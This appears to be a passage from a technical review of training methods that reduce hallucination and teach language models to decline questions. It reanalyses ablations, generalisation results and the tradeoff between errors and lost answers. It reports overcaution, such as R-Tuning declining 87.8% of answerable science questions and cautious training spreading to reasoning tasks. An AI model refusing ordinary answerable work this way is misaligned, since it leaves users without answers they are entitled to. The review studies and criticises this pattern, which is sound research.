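Auto-CEI adjusts the number of reasoning steps a model must write before "I don't know" earns credit. In an ablation, Zhao and colleagues kept that threshold at its starting value. The last column below gives their objective f, calculated from the published figures with λ = 0.2. The other columns are percentages.

| Task | Threshold | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Precision | f |
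|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoardgameQA | Fixed | 56.1 | 34.4 | 9.5 | 85.6 | 0.8156 |
| BoardgameQA | Adjusted | 59.7 | 29.4 | 10.9 | 84.5 | 0.8174 |
| MATH | Fixed | 27.1 | 47.9 | 25.0 | 52.1 | 0.5208 |
| MATH | Adjusted | 35.6 | 36.1 | 28.4 | 55.6 | 0.5729 |
| Blocksworld | Fixed | 68.4 | 26.8 | 4.8 | 93.4 | 0.8939 |
| Blocksworld | Adjusted | 74.8 | 18.3 | 6.9 | 91.5 | 0.8956 |

Adjusting the threshold raised f by about 0.05 on MATH and by only 0.002 on the other two tasks. This part of Auto-CEI reduces over-refusal, but it makes the model hallucinate slightly more, since the error rate rose on all three tasks. Between 71% and 75% of the additional answers were right, so the change is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 2.5 times the benefit of a right one.

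MATH is the only task where precision also rose. Even there, the curriculum may not explain all of the improvement, because each new threshold brings another run of expert iteration and the control had only one. A better control would start at the final threshold and train for just as long. That would show whether moving the threshold gradually matters, or whether the search finds a good setting that a developer could have used from the start. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that for some values of λ, a single run might already reach the best f.

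### A frozen opponent

Yang and colleagues tested whether the generator of fake hallucinations in Hallucination Self-Play has to keep improving. They replaced it with the untrained base model and gave the detector the same amount of reinforcement learning. They used Qwen3-4B and tested it on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 tests of whether a document supports a claim. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims.

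| Detector | Frozen generator | Evolving generator |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| After one round | 83.3 | 83.8 |
| After two rounds | 73.6 | 84.4 |

After one round, the frozen generator was nearly as good as the evolving one, giving higher scores on four of the 11 tests and tying on two. After two rounds, it was 10.8 points behind. Yang and colleagues conclude that the gains over several rounds come from the generator evolving, not from extra training.

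But most of that gap comes from the frozen version getting worse in the second round, when it lost 9.7 points while the evolving version gained 0.6. A developer with a frozen generator could stop after one round and be only 1.1 points behind the full method.

The collapse is also hard to explain. The detector's score fell nine points below where it started. Yang and colleagues expect fake hallucinations from a fixed generator to become too easy for the detector to learn from, but that would only make its score level off. The detector may have learned the quirks of one generator and become worse at detecting other hallucinations.

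Another possibility is mislabelled data. The full method selects training examples that the previous detector sometimes missed. If Yang and colleagues selected the frozen generator's examples in the same way, a better detector would have caught most of the obvious fakes, and more of the remaining examples labelled as hallucinations might be true answers. They checked samples from the evolved generator by hand but report no such check for the frozen one.

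SPICE also improved less when its question writer stayed fixed, which makes the basic finding more believable, though its tests measured reasoning rather than hallucination. The two results suggest that when a model learns from an opponent over several rounds, the opponent should change too.

### KARL's reward and its schedule

KARL gives credit for "I don't know" only when all eight attempts at a question fail, and it uses a plain right-or-wrong reward for half the questions in the first half of training. Gao and colleagues varied both the adaptive reward and this schedule on Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the questions and number of steps the same. Their results on NaturalQuestions are below, in percent.

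| Version | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed three-valued reward | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 |
| Boundary-aware reward from the start | 36.0 | 50.0 | 14.0 |
| Full method | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |
| Second stage omitted | 50.6 | 18.0 | 31.4 |

The first two rows isolate the adaptive reward, which had a small effect. Correct answers rose by 1.1 points and errors by 2.5. The effect was larger on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, where correct answers rose from 39.0% to 52.7% and errors from 4.0% to 8.3%. Even that increase may not require adaptation, because a fixed reward that gave less credit for declining would also make the model answer more. Gao and colleagues didn't try one.

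The schedule had a larger effect. The full method answered 9.4 percentage points more of the questions than the version that used the boundary-aware reward from the start, and 71% of those additional answers were right. Omitting the second stage raised the share of questions answered by another 22.6 points, but only 35% of those additional answers were right. The full method is therefore the best of the three boundary-aware versions when the penalty for a wrong answer is between about 0.5 and 2.5 times the credit for a right one.

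These results don't quite show that the order of the stages matters. The full method applies the right-or-wrong reward to a quarter of the questions overall, all in the first half of training. The missing control is a version that spreads that quarter evenly through training. Averaging the version that never used this reward with the one that used it for half the questions throughout gives a rough estimate for that control of 43.3% correct and 22.7% wrong. The full method has about the same accuracy and an error rate six points lower, so the order probably helps, if results change roughly linearly with the share of questions given this reward.

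That condition is doubtful. Extending the first stage from none of the training to all of it raised accuracy steadily, as expected. But raising the share of plain-reward questions within that stage from 50% to 75% lowered final accuracy from 42.7% to 39.3%, even though this should have encouraged answering. Separate training runs may differ by a few points by chance.

One effect of the schedule is too large to be chance. When every question in the first stage used the right-or-wrong reward, the model stopped declining to answer and did not resume in the second stage. It finished with 55.5% correct and 44.5% wrong, almost the same as with no second stage.

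### Sorting from easy to hard

In *Teaching with Lies* (May 2025), Pandit, Vinod and colleagues trained a detector called HaluCheck on synthetic falsehoods in order of difficulty. They started with 17,000 examples from MedHallu and HaluEval, two datasets of deliberately false answers. A fact-checking model called MiniCheck estimated how well the source text seemed to support each falsehood. For example, the claim that induction chemotherapy plays a critical role in preventing the spread of early nasopharyngeal cancer scored 43%. A higher score means a more convincing falsehood, so the researchers discarded those below 25% and sorted the rest from low to high. They then used DPO to train two small Llama models on the examples in that order.

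| Model | Training examples | F1 on MedHallu | F1 on HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Random | 52.8 | 44.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Curriculum | 66.4 | 61.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Random | 69.4 | 63.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Curriculum | 75.9 | 75.3 |

The smaller model's gains are close to meaningless. Its accuracy after the curriculum was 52.7% on MedHallu and 46.8% on HaluEval, about the same as random guessing. When half the answers are hallucinations, a detector that flags every answer scores an F1 of 67. The published figures imply that this model flagged more than 90% of the MedHallu answers, so its higher F1 could come entirely from flagging more answers.

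The larger model did learn to detect hallucinations, with accuracy of 78.2% and 76.7%. (Another table gives its HaluEval F1 as 73.3, which fits the published precision and accuracy better than 75.3 does.) It is unclear whether the order helped. Pandit and colleagues describe the control as random selection of negative examples and compare it to "a grab-bag of arbitrary failures", so it may have used different falsehoods rather than the same ones in random order. Discarding the easy falsehoods accounts for little of the gain, since keeping them lowered the average F1 by only 1.3 points.

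The model also went through the sorted data several times, returning to the easiest examples after the hardest, so the training didn't simply progress from easy to hard.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) included a proper shuffled control in *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs*, a study of models that describe images, where a hallucination is a statement that the picture contradicts. They collected about 21,000 pairs of images and texts that differ in a small but important detail. Their difficulty score is the sum of the model's uncertainty, the similarity in meaning between the two images, and the difference in their visual structure. They trained LLaVA-v1.6-7B with a variant of DPO on 5,000 easy pairs, then 9,000 medium ones, then 7,000 hard ones. After each stage, they updated the frozen copy of the model that DPO uses for comparison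 to the latest version.

They tested the sorting and the replacement separately. The table converts their percentages into numbers of responses with a hallucination.

| Data | Frozen copy | Object HalBench (of 300) | MMHal-Bench (of 96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted | Replaced | 21 | 31 |
| Sorted | Kept | 29 | 36 |
| Shuffled | Replaced | 27 | 38 |
| Shuffled | Kept | 27 | 40 |

When the frozen copy was replaced, sorting removed hallucinations from six responses on one test and seven on the other. Li and colleagues present the first result as a 22% reduction, but differences this small could easily be chance. When the frozen copy was kept, sorting made no clear difference, helping slightly on one test and hurting slightly on the other. The paper's new training objective mattered more than sorting. Under the same sorted schedule, a simpler objective that compared only texts left hallucinations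 in 32 responses on the first test and 51 on the second.

Reversing the order made a larger difference. Training from hard to easy ended with 37 hallucinated responses on Object HalBench, 16 more than training from easy to hard and 10 more than shuffling. This suggests that finishing with the easy data does harm, though the cause may be its lack of variety rather than its easiness, since most of the easy pairs came from a single dataset.

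Li and colleagues also cite the model's improvement from stage to stage as evidence for the curriculum, but each stage adds data and training as well as difficulty. The improvement wasn't consistent either. For the larger LLaVA-v1.5-13B, the hard stage raised the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 39% to 46%.

### A theorem about self-chosen practice

Mathematics gives a more general reason to expect adaptation to help. Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I*, a paper first released in March, prove that a model can need far fewer worked solutions if its own mistakes determine which questions it studies. In their setting, a teacher can write out full solutions, which is expensive, while a verifier cheaply checks final answers. The algorithm works as follows:

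1. It requests solutions to a small batch of questions and trains a model to get about three quarters of such questions right.
2. The verifier checks the model's answers to new questions, and the algorithm builds the next batch mostly from those it got wrong.
3. It trains another model on that batch and repeats the process. The final answer to any question is the one that most of the models give.

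Let ε be the target error rate and d a measure of how complex the family of models is (roughly, how many answers it can set independently). Ignoring logarithmic factors, training on solutions to every question takes about d/ε solutions, while the self-chosen curriculum takes about d. Lowering the target from 10% errors to 1% therefore means the ordinary method needs about ten times as many solutions, while the curriculum needs barely more. The curriculum algorithm still has to check about d/ε questions, but most of them need no worked solution.

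A second theorem covers reinforcement learning without a teacher. If the starting model has at least a 1 in C chance of producing the correct reasoning for any question, the number of rollouts falls from about dC/ε to about dC + d/ε. With C at 100 and a target error rate of 1%, it falls from about 10,000d to about 200d.

Neither result assumes anything about how difficult the questions are or how the difficulty varies. The main results do assume that some model in the family answers every question correctly, that each question has exactly one right answer, that the models are deterministic, and that the verifier never makes a mistake. An extension to models with random outputs gives a weaker guarantee.

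The theorem concerns how many solutions are needed to reach a given error rate. It doesn't establish a reduction in hallucination, because the ordinary method reaches the same error rate with enough solutions. It also leaves no role for abstention, since the target is a model that knows every answer. It helps little with unrelated facts. A family of models that can store any birthday for each of a million people has a d of at least a million, so even the improved bound amounts to teaching every birthday.

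The guarantee applies only to final answers. Rajaraman and colleagues show that if every reasoning step must also match the teacher's, the saving disappears, because the verifier never checks the steps. A model could meet the guarantee while giving false reasons for correct answers.

The perfect verifier is the hardest assumption to meet for factual questions. Suppose a model is right 98% of the time and the answer key is wrong for a random 2% of questions. About half of the model's apparent failures are then correct answers that the key marks wrong. If an algorithm concentrates on failures, about half of its training would teach the model errors, whereas with random selection only one question in fifty would have a wrong key. Rajaraman and colleagues leave imperfect verification as an open problem. Self-made questions can fall far short of perfect verification, as in R-Zero, where most of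 the answer keys were wrong by the fourth round.

The sequel, *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026), lets the learner build its own practice problems by cutting a long calculation into short pieces, learning those, and joining the solutions. For a calculation of T steps, the number of intermediate results it must ask for grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of T, whereas labelling every step requires T labels. The proof covers only deterministic machines whose next state depends solely on the current state and the next input. Cutting up a problem works there because each piece is a complete problem in itself, but a question about a historical figure can't always be divided that way.

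### Where adaptation has mattered

The best evidence for adaptation comes from Hallucination Self-Play's second round and from KARL's schedule. Hallucination Self-Play's detector got worse against an unchanging generator, and without KARL's schedule, the model either declined to answer too often or stopped declining altogether. Adaptation seems most useful for preventing failures like these in longer training. There is much less evidence that it improves a fixed recipe that already works, and no convincing evidence that sorting tasks from easy to hard helps by itself.

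The main benefit of adapting a reward to the model has been more correct answers, not fewer false ones. Auto-CEI's moving threshold and KARL's boundary-aware reward both led to more errors than the fixed rewards they replaced. Each ablation used one model and reported one result per setting, so differences of two or three points are weak evidence. Repeating the runs against an equally carefully tuned fixed reward would be more informative than testing another new curriculum.

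## Do the gains hold outside the training tasks?

Most of the papers covered so far say that their gains generalise, but they use the word for five tests of very different difficulty.

The easiest test of whether the gains hold uses new examples of the same task. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) trained models to decline questions with missing information. Their method, SURE, uses a GRPO reward that penalises reasoning that continues after the model has worked out whether anything is missing. Abstention improved by an average of 14.7% on new questions from the two benchmarks that supplied the training data. This rules out memorised answers as the explanation, but the models may have learned what unanswerable questions look like in those benchmarks.

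Other tests change the answer format or the subject, for example from general knowledge to medicine. Small details of format can matter. Abstain-QA, a multiple-choice test, originally includes "I don't know" as an option. Liang and colleagues removed it because a question with that option always has a valid choice, so their model had to decline in its own words.

A more demanding approach is to test for a different kind of hallucination than the model was trained to avoid, for example by training on recall and testing on reasoning. Some researchers also train on short answers and test on long ones, where the model has to leave out doubtful details instead of declining the whole question.

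| What changes | Method | Training task | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | SURE | Two abstention benchmarks | New questions from both | Abstention up 14.7% |
| Subject | KARL | Google queries | Biomedical questions | Errors 43.9% → 9.5% |
| Subject | Prereq-Tune | Invented medical topics | Biographies | 44.1% of claims correct, against 32.7% with ordinary fine-tuning |
| Format | Abstain-R1 | Mostly maths problems | Multiple-choice questions | Correct refusals 30.0% → 40.1% |
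| Format and subject | KARL | Google queries | Multiple-choice science | Errors 18.0% → 10.9% |
| Kind of hallucination | KARL | Google queries | School maths | Errors 15.8% → 12.6%, with 1.3% declined |
| Length | CANOE | Short questions about a passage | News summaries | Fully supported 64.2% → 74.4% |
| Length | SynTra | Names from a list | Clinical notes | Hallucinations 47.0% → 28.6% (Orca), 50.2% → 42.3% (Vicuna) |

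None of these experiments trained a model on recall and then measured whether it stuck to a supplied document. The dataset design in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) would help with such a comparison. It keeps recall questions and document questions in separate sets and reserves one set of each for out-of-distribution tests.

### KARL on unfamiliar questions

In one of the fullest comparisons, Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on NaturalQuestions with several methods, then tested it on BioASQ (biomedical questions) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions). The figures are percentages.

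| Method | BioASQ: correct | Declined | Wrong | ARC: correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 55.8 | 0.3 | 43.9 | 81.7 | 0.3 | 18.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 53.4 | 0.0 | 46.6 | 77.6 | 0.0 | 22.4 |
| R-Tuning | 27.9 | 65.6 | 6.5 | 10.3 | 87.8 | 1.9 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 66.0 | 0.0 | 34.0 | 82.4 | 0.0 | 17.6 |
| Three-valued reward | 39.0 | 57.0 | 4.0 | 71.9 | 18.1 | 10.0 |
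| KARL | 57.7 | 32.8 | 9.5 | 80.0 | 9.1 | 10.9 |

On the biomedical questions, KARL removed more than three quarters of the errors and slightly raised accuracy. The three-valued reward left even fewer errors, but accuracy fell to 39.0%. R-Tuning declined to answer 87.8% of the multiple-choice questions, and its accuracy on them fell from 81.7% to 10.3%.

KARL's results were weaker on Qwen2.5-7B. Errors on BioASQ fell from 35.0% to 21.8% with almost no change in accuracy, but errors on ARC fell only from 11.1% to 10.5%.

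The caution that Llama learned on factual questions hardly carried over to school maths. On GSM8K, it declined 1.3% of the problems and its errors fell to 12.6%, mostly because it answered more problems correctly. The caution carried over better to BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks, where the model declined 11.3%. Errors fell from 33.6% to 26.2%, and accuracy fell from 64.3% to 62.5%.

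Gao and colleagues didn't test long answers. They capped responses to factual questions at 64 tokens (word pieces) during training, and they say a reward with only three outcomes is less suited to long-form writing.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

Supervised fine-tuning made Llama worse on both sets in the table and on TriviaQA, where errors rose from 27.1% to 29.8%. Training with the right-or-wrong reward on the same 19,200 questions improved accuracy on all three sets.

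Part of this difference may come from fine-tuning on facts the model didn't already know. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues found that the larger the share of new facts in the fine-tuning data, the more the model hallucinated. Llama answered only 38.7% of NaturalQuestions correctly before training, so many of the answers in its fine-tuning data were probably new to it. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model must produce a right answer itself before training can reward it. Gao and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the two methods differ in other ways.

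Later work has looked for the mechanism. According to the review in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Kang and colleagues (2024) found that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions the way its training data answered unfamiliar examples, so it answers confidently if those examples had confident answers. This suggests why relabelling unfamiliar examples "I don't know", as many abstention methods do, can work. Sun and colleagues (2025) found that after a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

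The 2026 experiments described earlier complicate the original finding. Becker and colleagues found that training on biographies did about as much harm when half the claims were unknown to the model as when all of them were, so the harm may not grow steadily with the share of new facts, at least in long answers. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* greatly reduced the harm by limiting how far the model could change, so trainers can also manage the risk.

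### Three explanations for the same refusals

Suppose a model trained on trivia starts declining biomedical questions and makes fewer errors. Any of three changes could explain the lower error rate. The model may have learned to use some internal signal of whether it can answer correctly, become more likely to decline questions of any kind, or learned to recognise styles of question that usually led to "I don't know" in training.

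The best way to tell these explanations apart is to compare how often the model declines known and unknown questions of the same style. A model with a sense of its own knowledge should decline the unknown ones much more often. If it has only become more cautious, it should decline both about equally often. A model that recognises styles might decline far more questions in one dataset than in another, but within each dataset it should decline known and unknown questions at similar rates.

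A rough check using Gao and colleagues' results shows that R-Tuning's refusals on ARC were no better than random. Before training, Llama answered about 82% of the questions correctly, so if it had refused at random, about 82% of the withheld answers would have been right. R-Tuning reduced correct answers by 71.4 points and wrong ones by 16.1, so about 82% of the answers it withheld would also have been right.

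KARL did much better. Assuming its model would otherwise have answered like the one trained with the right-or-wrong reward, only about a quarter of the answers it withheld on ARC and BioASQ would have been right, compared with 58% and 47% for the three-valued reward and 82% and 66% for random refusals. These are estimates, since each method also changes which questions the model can answer, but they suggest that KARL's model had learned something about its own knowledge that carried over to new subjects.

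An and Xu (2025) measured this more directly in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*. They call a test question known if the original model answered it correctly and unknown if it didn't, then score the trained model on both groups. Their method, FiSCoRe, samples ten answers to each training question and groups them by meaning. The model earns a reward for marking an answer "sure" if at least five of the ten answers agree with it, and "unsure" if fewer do. A separate reward for correct answers discourages the model from repeating the same wrong answer. In testing, an answer marked "unsure" counts as declining to answer.

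They trained Llama-3-8B on ParaRel, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions about relations between things, and tested it on other sets, including SciQ's science questions. The table gives refusal rates calculated from their published scores. The rates are ranges because the scores don't show how many questions the models newly learned to answer.

| Method | Test | Known questions declined | Unknown questions declined |
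|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | ParaRel (training task) | 14–25% | 75–77% |
| R-Tuning | SciQ | 71–80% | 81–85% |
| FiSCoRe | SciQ | 14–31% | 46–50% |

On its training task, R-Tuning seemed to teach the model to distinguish questions it could answer from those it couldn't. But on SciQ, the model declined almost as many known questions as unknown ones, and its accuracy was 14.6%, compared with 65.3% for the original model. Success on new examples of the training task is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to judge its own knowledge. FiSCoRe better preserved the distinction between known and unknown questions, but it still answered about half of the unknown ones.

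The choice of training questions also seems to matter. *Purging the Gray Zone* trained the same model with R-Tuning on TriviaQA, whose questions are far more varied than ParaRel's. The model's score for answering known questions on SciQ was 69.9, compared with 32.1 in An and Xu's experiment. The two papers used different graders, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

*Purging the Gray Zone* found that a model's internal states for known and unknown questions overlap considerably, so even a model that used these signals perfectly would make mistakes. The paper's remedy is to train only on the quarter of questions that a probe classifies most confidently. On SciQ, this raised a combined score for answering known questions and declining unknown ones from 63.5 to 68.3 for Llama, but only from 59.3 to 59.8 for Qwen3-8B.

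A refusal doesn't prove that the model lacks the answer. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sampled more responses to each of a set of questions that Llama-3-8B had declined even with documents to consult. When the model did answer, it was usually wrong on many of these questions, but on some it was right more than half the time, and on a few nearly always.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested whether models decline to answer because of the question itself or because they tend to decline in general. It gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, each once with the right answer among the options and once without it. With the right answer present, abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63% across the models. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 points on average.

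The wording of a test can also produce refusals. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) checks for this by removing the "Unknown" option after a model has chosen it and asking again. If the model then answers correctly more often than chance, it had probably chosen "Unknown" for a reason other than ignorance. This check would be useful in studies of trained models, since several of those studies offer "I don't know" in every prompt.

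### AbstentionBench and its successors

When the same researchers design both the training and the test, the test can end up being another version of the training task. AbstentionBench is a useful independent check because Kirichenko and colleagues assembled it from 20 datasets, most of them by other researchers. It covers six reasons for abstaining: nobody knows the answer, the question rests on a false premise, the answer is subjective, the model's information is out of date, the context lacks a necessary detail, or the user's intent is unclear.

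Abstention varied greatly between datasets. Models declined to answer nearly all the questions in a small dataset about things nobody knows, but almost none in MediQ, a set of medical cases with missing details. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a version from each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training increased abstention for most of the six reasons, but not when the context lacked a detail. The last stage, reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers, then reduced abstention.

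Two studies from 2026 trained models on other data and tested them on AbstentionBench. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on 656 questions from CRAG, all of which have answers. It starts with TruthRL's three-valued reward and adds 1 − 2p to the advantage of each refusal, where p is the share of right answers among the attempts at that question. This encourages refusing when most attempts fail and discourages it when most succeed.

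For Llama, TIAR scored higher than the plain three-valued reward on 17 of the 31 parts of the benchmark, about what chance would give if the two methods were equally good. The score is F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions the model declines to answer with the share of its refusals that are justified. The main results don't include the untrained models, so they show how the methods compare but not how much any method improved abstention.

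Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, made a larger jump, from mathematics to the whole benchmark. Their method, GracefulRL, addresses the abstention trap that Gao and colleagues identified. Instead of maximising the average reward, it maximises

(1 − c) · log P(correct) + c · log(1 − P(wrong)),

where c sets how much the model should prefer declining to being wrong. The first logarithm falls without limit as the chance of a correct answer approaches zero, so training keeps pushing the model to solve problems even when it declines nearly all of them. They trained one model at five values of c, each with its own instruction in the prompt. At c = 0 the instruction was to attempt every problem, and at 0.8 it was to be "quite careful and avoid guessing".

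On competition maths problems from AIME, the error rate of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 79.1% with the boldest instruction to 8.9% with the most careful one, while accuracy fell by only 3.1 points. On AbstentionBench, the average F1 rose from 0.472 at c = 0.2 to 0.677 at c = 0.8. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a general-purpose model of the same size, scored 0.590.

A model can get a high F1 score by refusing often, so the transfer from maths to subjects such as history and medicine may be weaker than it looks. About 45% of the questions in this test were unanswerable, so a model that declined every question would score about 0.62 on the whole set. (Arora and colleagues average the scores of separate datasets, so the exact figure for their measure would differ.) At its most careful, the trained model scored only slightly higher than that, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored slightly lower. The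 effect of the careful instruction also varied between datasets. The results show that the instruction makes the model decline more often on unfamiliar subjects, but they are weak evidence that it declines the right questions.

AbstentionBench also can't show whether a model recognises its own ignorance. Like SelfAware, it penalises a model for declining an answerable question that it would have got wrong, as Arora and colleagues acknowledge. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes the same criticism of abstention benchmarks in general, because their categories depend on the question and not on the model answering it. An and Xu avoid this problem by dividing questions into known and unknown, but researchers have to repeat the division for every model.

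### Do results from small models apply to large ones?

Nearly all the training experiments in this literature use models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models. Researchers have more evidence about how abstention varies with size in models that other developers have already trained.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared versions of Llama with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that size had almost no effect on average abstention. The large commercial models they tested, including GPT-4o and o1, were only slightly better at abstaining than much smaller open ones. The drop in abstention after reinforcement learning also appeared in the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu.

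Tsvilodub and colleagues found a similar pattern in reasoning models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All of them were worse at declining unanswerable questions than at answering answerable ones, and worse at declining than the 83 people in a comparison experiment. The non-reasoning versions of the same models were better at declining than at answering, so the problem seems to come from reasoning training rather than small size.

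Pan and colleagues compared their 8-billion-parameter model with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, all since superseded. On questions whose answers nobody knows, TIAR had the highest F1, at 95.8, against 93.9 for Claude. They conclude that recognising the limits of knowledge doesn't require massive scale, but the set contains only 46 questions, so the lead over Claude amounts to about one question. The samples for some other sets seem to have been even smaller. On a set of controversial questions, the same TIAR model scored 92.9 in this comparison and 76.2 in the main results.

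Size could matter more for questions that have answers. Kirichenko and colleagues cite Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who found that larger models, when prompted suitably, estimate their chance of being right more accurately. A larger model may therefore have a better internal signal for abstention training to use. AbstentionBench wouldn't necessarily reveal this, because it tests whether a model can recognize that a question is unanswerable, rather than whether it knows the answer.

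The reward arithmetic is the same for models of any size, but the effect sizes are much less likely to carry over. KARL depends on questions that the model keeps failing, and a frontier model would easily answer many of Llama's training questions. A developer would need harder questions and would have to remeasure the tradeoff between errors and lost answers.

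## What the gains cost

How many correct answers a method loses depends on what it is compared with. In Gao and colleagues' NaturalQuestions results for Llama-3.1-8B, KARL's accuracy was 4.0 points above the untrained model's but 13.6 points below that of the right-or-wrong reward. The first comparison is relevant to a developer deciding whether to train at all, and the second to one choosing between rewards.

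### The break-even penalty

Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Under the earlier scoring rule, in which a wrong answer costs k points, a model that gets a share T of questions right and a share F wrong scores T − kF on average. If a bold model has shares T₁ and F₁ and a cautious one has T₂ and F₂, the cautious model scores higher when

k > (T₁ − T₂) / (F₁ − F₂).

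The right-hand side is the break-even penalty, which is the number of correct answers lost divided by the number of errors avoided. The cautious model is better only if one wrong answer outweighs more than that many correct answers.

For Llama on NaturalQuestions, KARL is the best of the three rewards in the range reported earlier, from about 0.5 to 1.5. The lower limit is KARL's loss of 13.6 points divided by the 27.0 points of errors it avoids. The upper limit comes from the same calculation with the three-valued reward as the more cautious model. The table gives the corresponding ranges for Gao and colleagues' other tests.

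| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions (training task) | 0.50 to 1.5 | 0.28 to 0.75 |
| TriviaQA | 0.61 to 2.8 | 0.68 to 1.4 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 0.34 to 3.4 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 0.36 to 9.0 | 0.21 to 1.6 |

KARL suits a wide range of uses with Llama and a narrower one with Qwen, where the range almost disappears on biomedical questions. Some of these limits are imprecise. The 9.0, for example, comes from dividing by an error difference of only 0.9 points.

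Llama's scores per 100 questions in two cases, a trivia game (TriviaQA) and a medical question (BioASQ), show how much the penalty matters.

| Use | Penalty | Right-or-wrong reward | KARL | Three-valued reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, wrong answers cost nothing | 0 | 77 | 68 | 61 |
| Trivia, a wrong answer loses a point | 1 | 54 | 59 | 55 |
| Medical, a wrong answer outweighs nine right ones | 9 | −240 | −28 | 3 |

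In the trivia game, KARL is the best choice if a wrong answer loses a point. In the medical case, only the model trained with the three-valued reward does better than a model that never answers, and only slightly. With a penalty of 10, all three would do worse than never answering, so a developer of a medical tool would need a more cautious model than any of these.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, which could let one model serve several uses. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) applies this idea in training. Its maths prompts give the points for each outcome and instruct the model to solve the problem or abstain.

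### Auto-CEI's losses

Auto-CEI has a lower break-even penalty than KARL. The table uses Zhao and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B to compare Auto-CEI with plain expert iteration, which never declines to answer.

| Task | Correct answers lost (points) | Errors avoided (points) | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.5 | 29.6 | 0.22 |
| BoardgameQA | 8.1 | 21.3 | 0.38 |
| Blocksworld | None (3.7 gained) | 22.0 | None |

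On Blocksworld, Auto-CEI improved both figures, so it comes out ahead at any penalty, although the gain in accuracy could be due to chance. With Mistral-7B on BoardgameQA, the break-even penalty was only 0.03. The break-even penalty for TruthRL's three-valued reward on CRAG was also low, at 0.10 without documents and 0.18 with them.

Comparing Auto-CEI with a model that never declines shows only how large the penalty for a wrong answer must be before Auto-CEI scores higher. On MATH, R-Tuning, which answers far fewer problems, overtakes Auto-CEI once that penalty passes about 1.0. Above about 1.5, declining every problem would score higher than any method Zhao and colleagues tested. Auto-CEI is therefore a good choice on MATH for someone who considers a wrong answer less harmful than a correct answer is useful, but it isn't accurate enough for someone who needs to rely on each answer.

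### Losses in reasoning and writing

Training a model to be cautious about facts can also make it decline other kinds of tasks. After Gao and colleagues trained Llama on NaturalQuestions with the three-valued reward, it declined 28.1% of the reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, and its accuracy fell from 64.3% to 53.4%. Qwen's accuracy fell from 67.5% to 61.5%. KARL avoided most of this damage.

Creative writing is also at risk, because a story needs invention and a summary should contain none. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HARPO*, tried to improve both together. They first trained a grader, based on Qwen3-4B, to find unsupported passages in a response and to choose the better of two pieces of writing. They then trained other models with GRPO, using a reward with two parts:

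- The faithfulness part is 1 if the grader finds nothing unsupported. Otherwise it is minus the share of the text that the grader flags.
- The writing part depends on how the response compares with a reference answer, and it counts only if the grader flags nothing.

The condition on the writing part stops a model from offsetting an invented detail with good style. Suppose the writing part runs from 0 to 1. If training averaged the two parts, a dull but faithful summary would earn 0.50, and a brilliant one with 5% of its text flagged would earn 0.475. Under HARPO's rule, they earn 1 and −0.05 respectively.

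The curriculum changes the mix of tasks. At step t of T, the share of creative-writing tasks is

0.9 × cos(πt / 2T) + 0.05.

Its share starts at 95%, is still 69% halfway through, and ends at 5%. Summaries and questions about documents make up the rest. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B. The hallucination columns are percentages of responses, and higher is better in the last two columns.

| Training | Summaries with a hallucination | Answers with a hallucination | Creative writing | Hard general prompts |
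|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 3.3 | 17.0 | 11.2 |
| Faithfulness reward only | 0.7 | 1.0 | 9.7 | 5.3 |
| Writing reward only | 24.3 | 2.7 | 43.4 | 11.5 |
| Average of both rewards | 3.7 | 0.9 | 28.8 | 5.6 |
| HARPO, writing tasks first | 1.1 | 1.0 | 27.5 | 12.4 |
| HARPO, random order | 4.1 | 1.2 | 23.7 | – |
| HARPO, writing tasks last | 9.6 | 1.7 | 34.3 | – |

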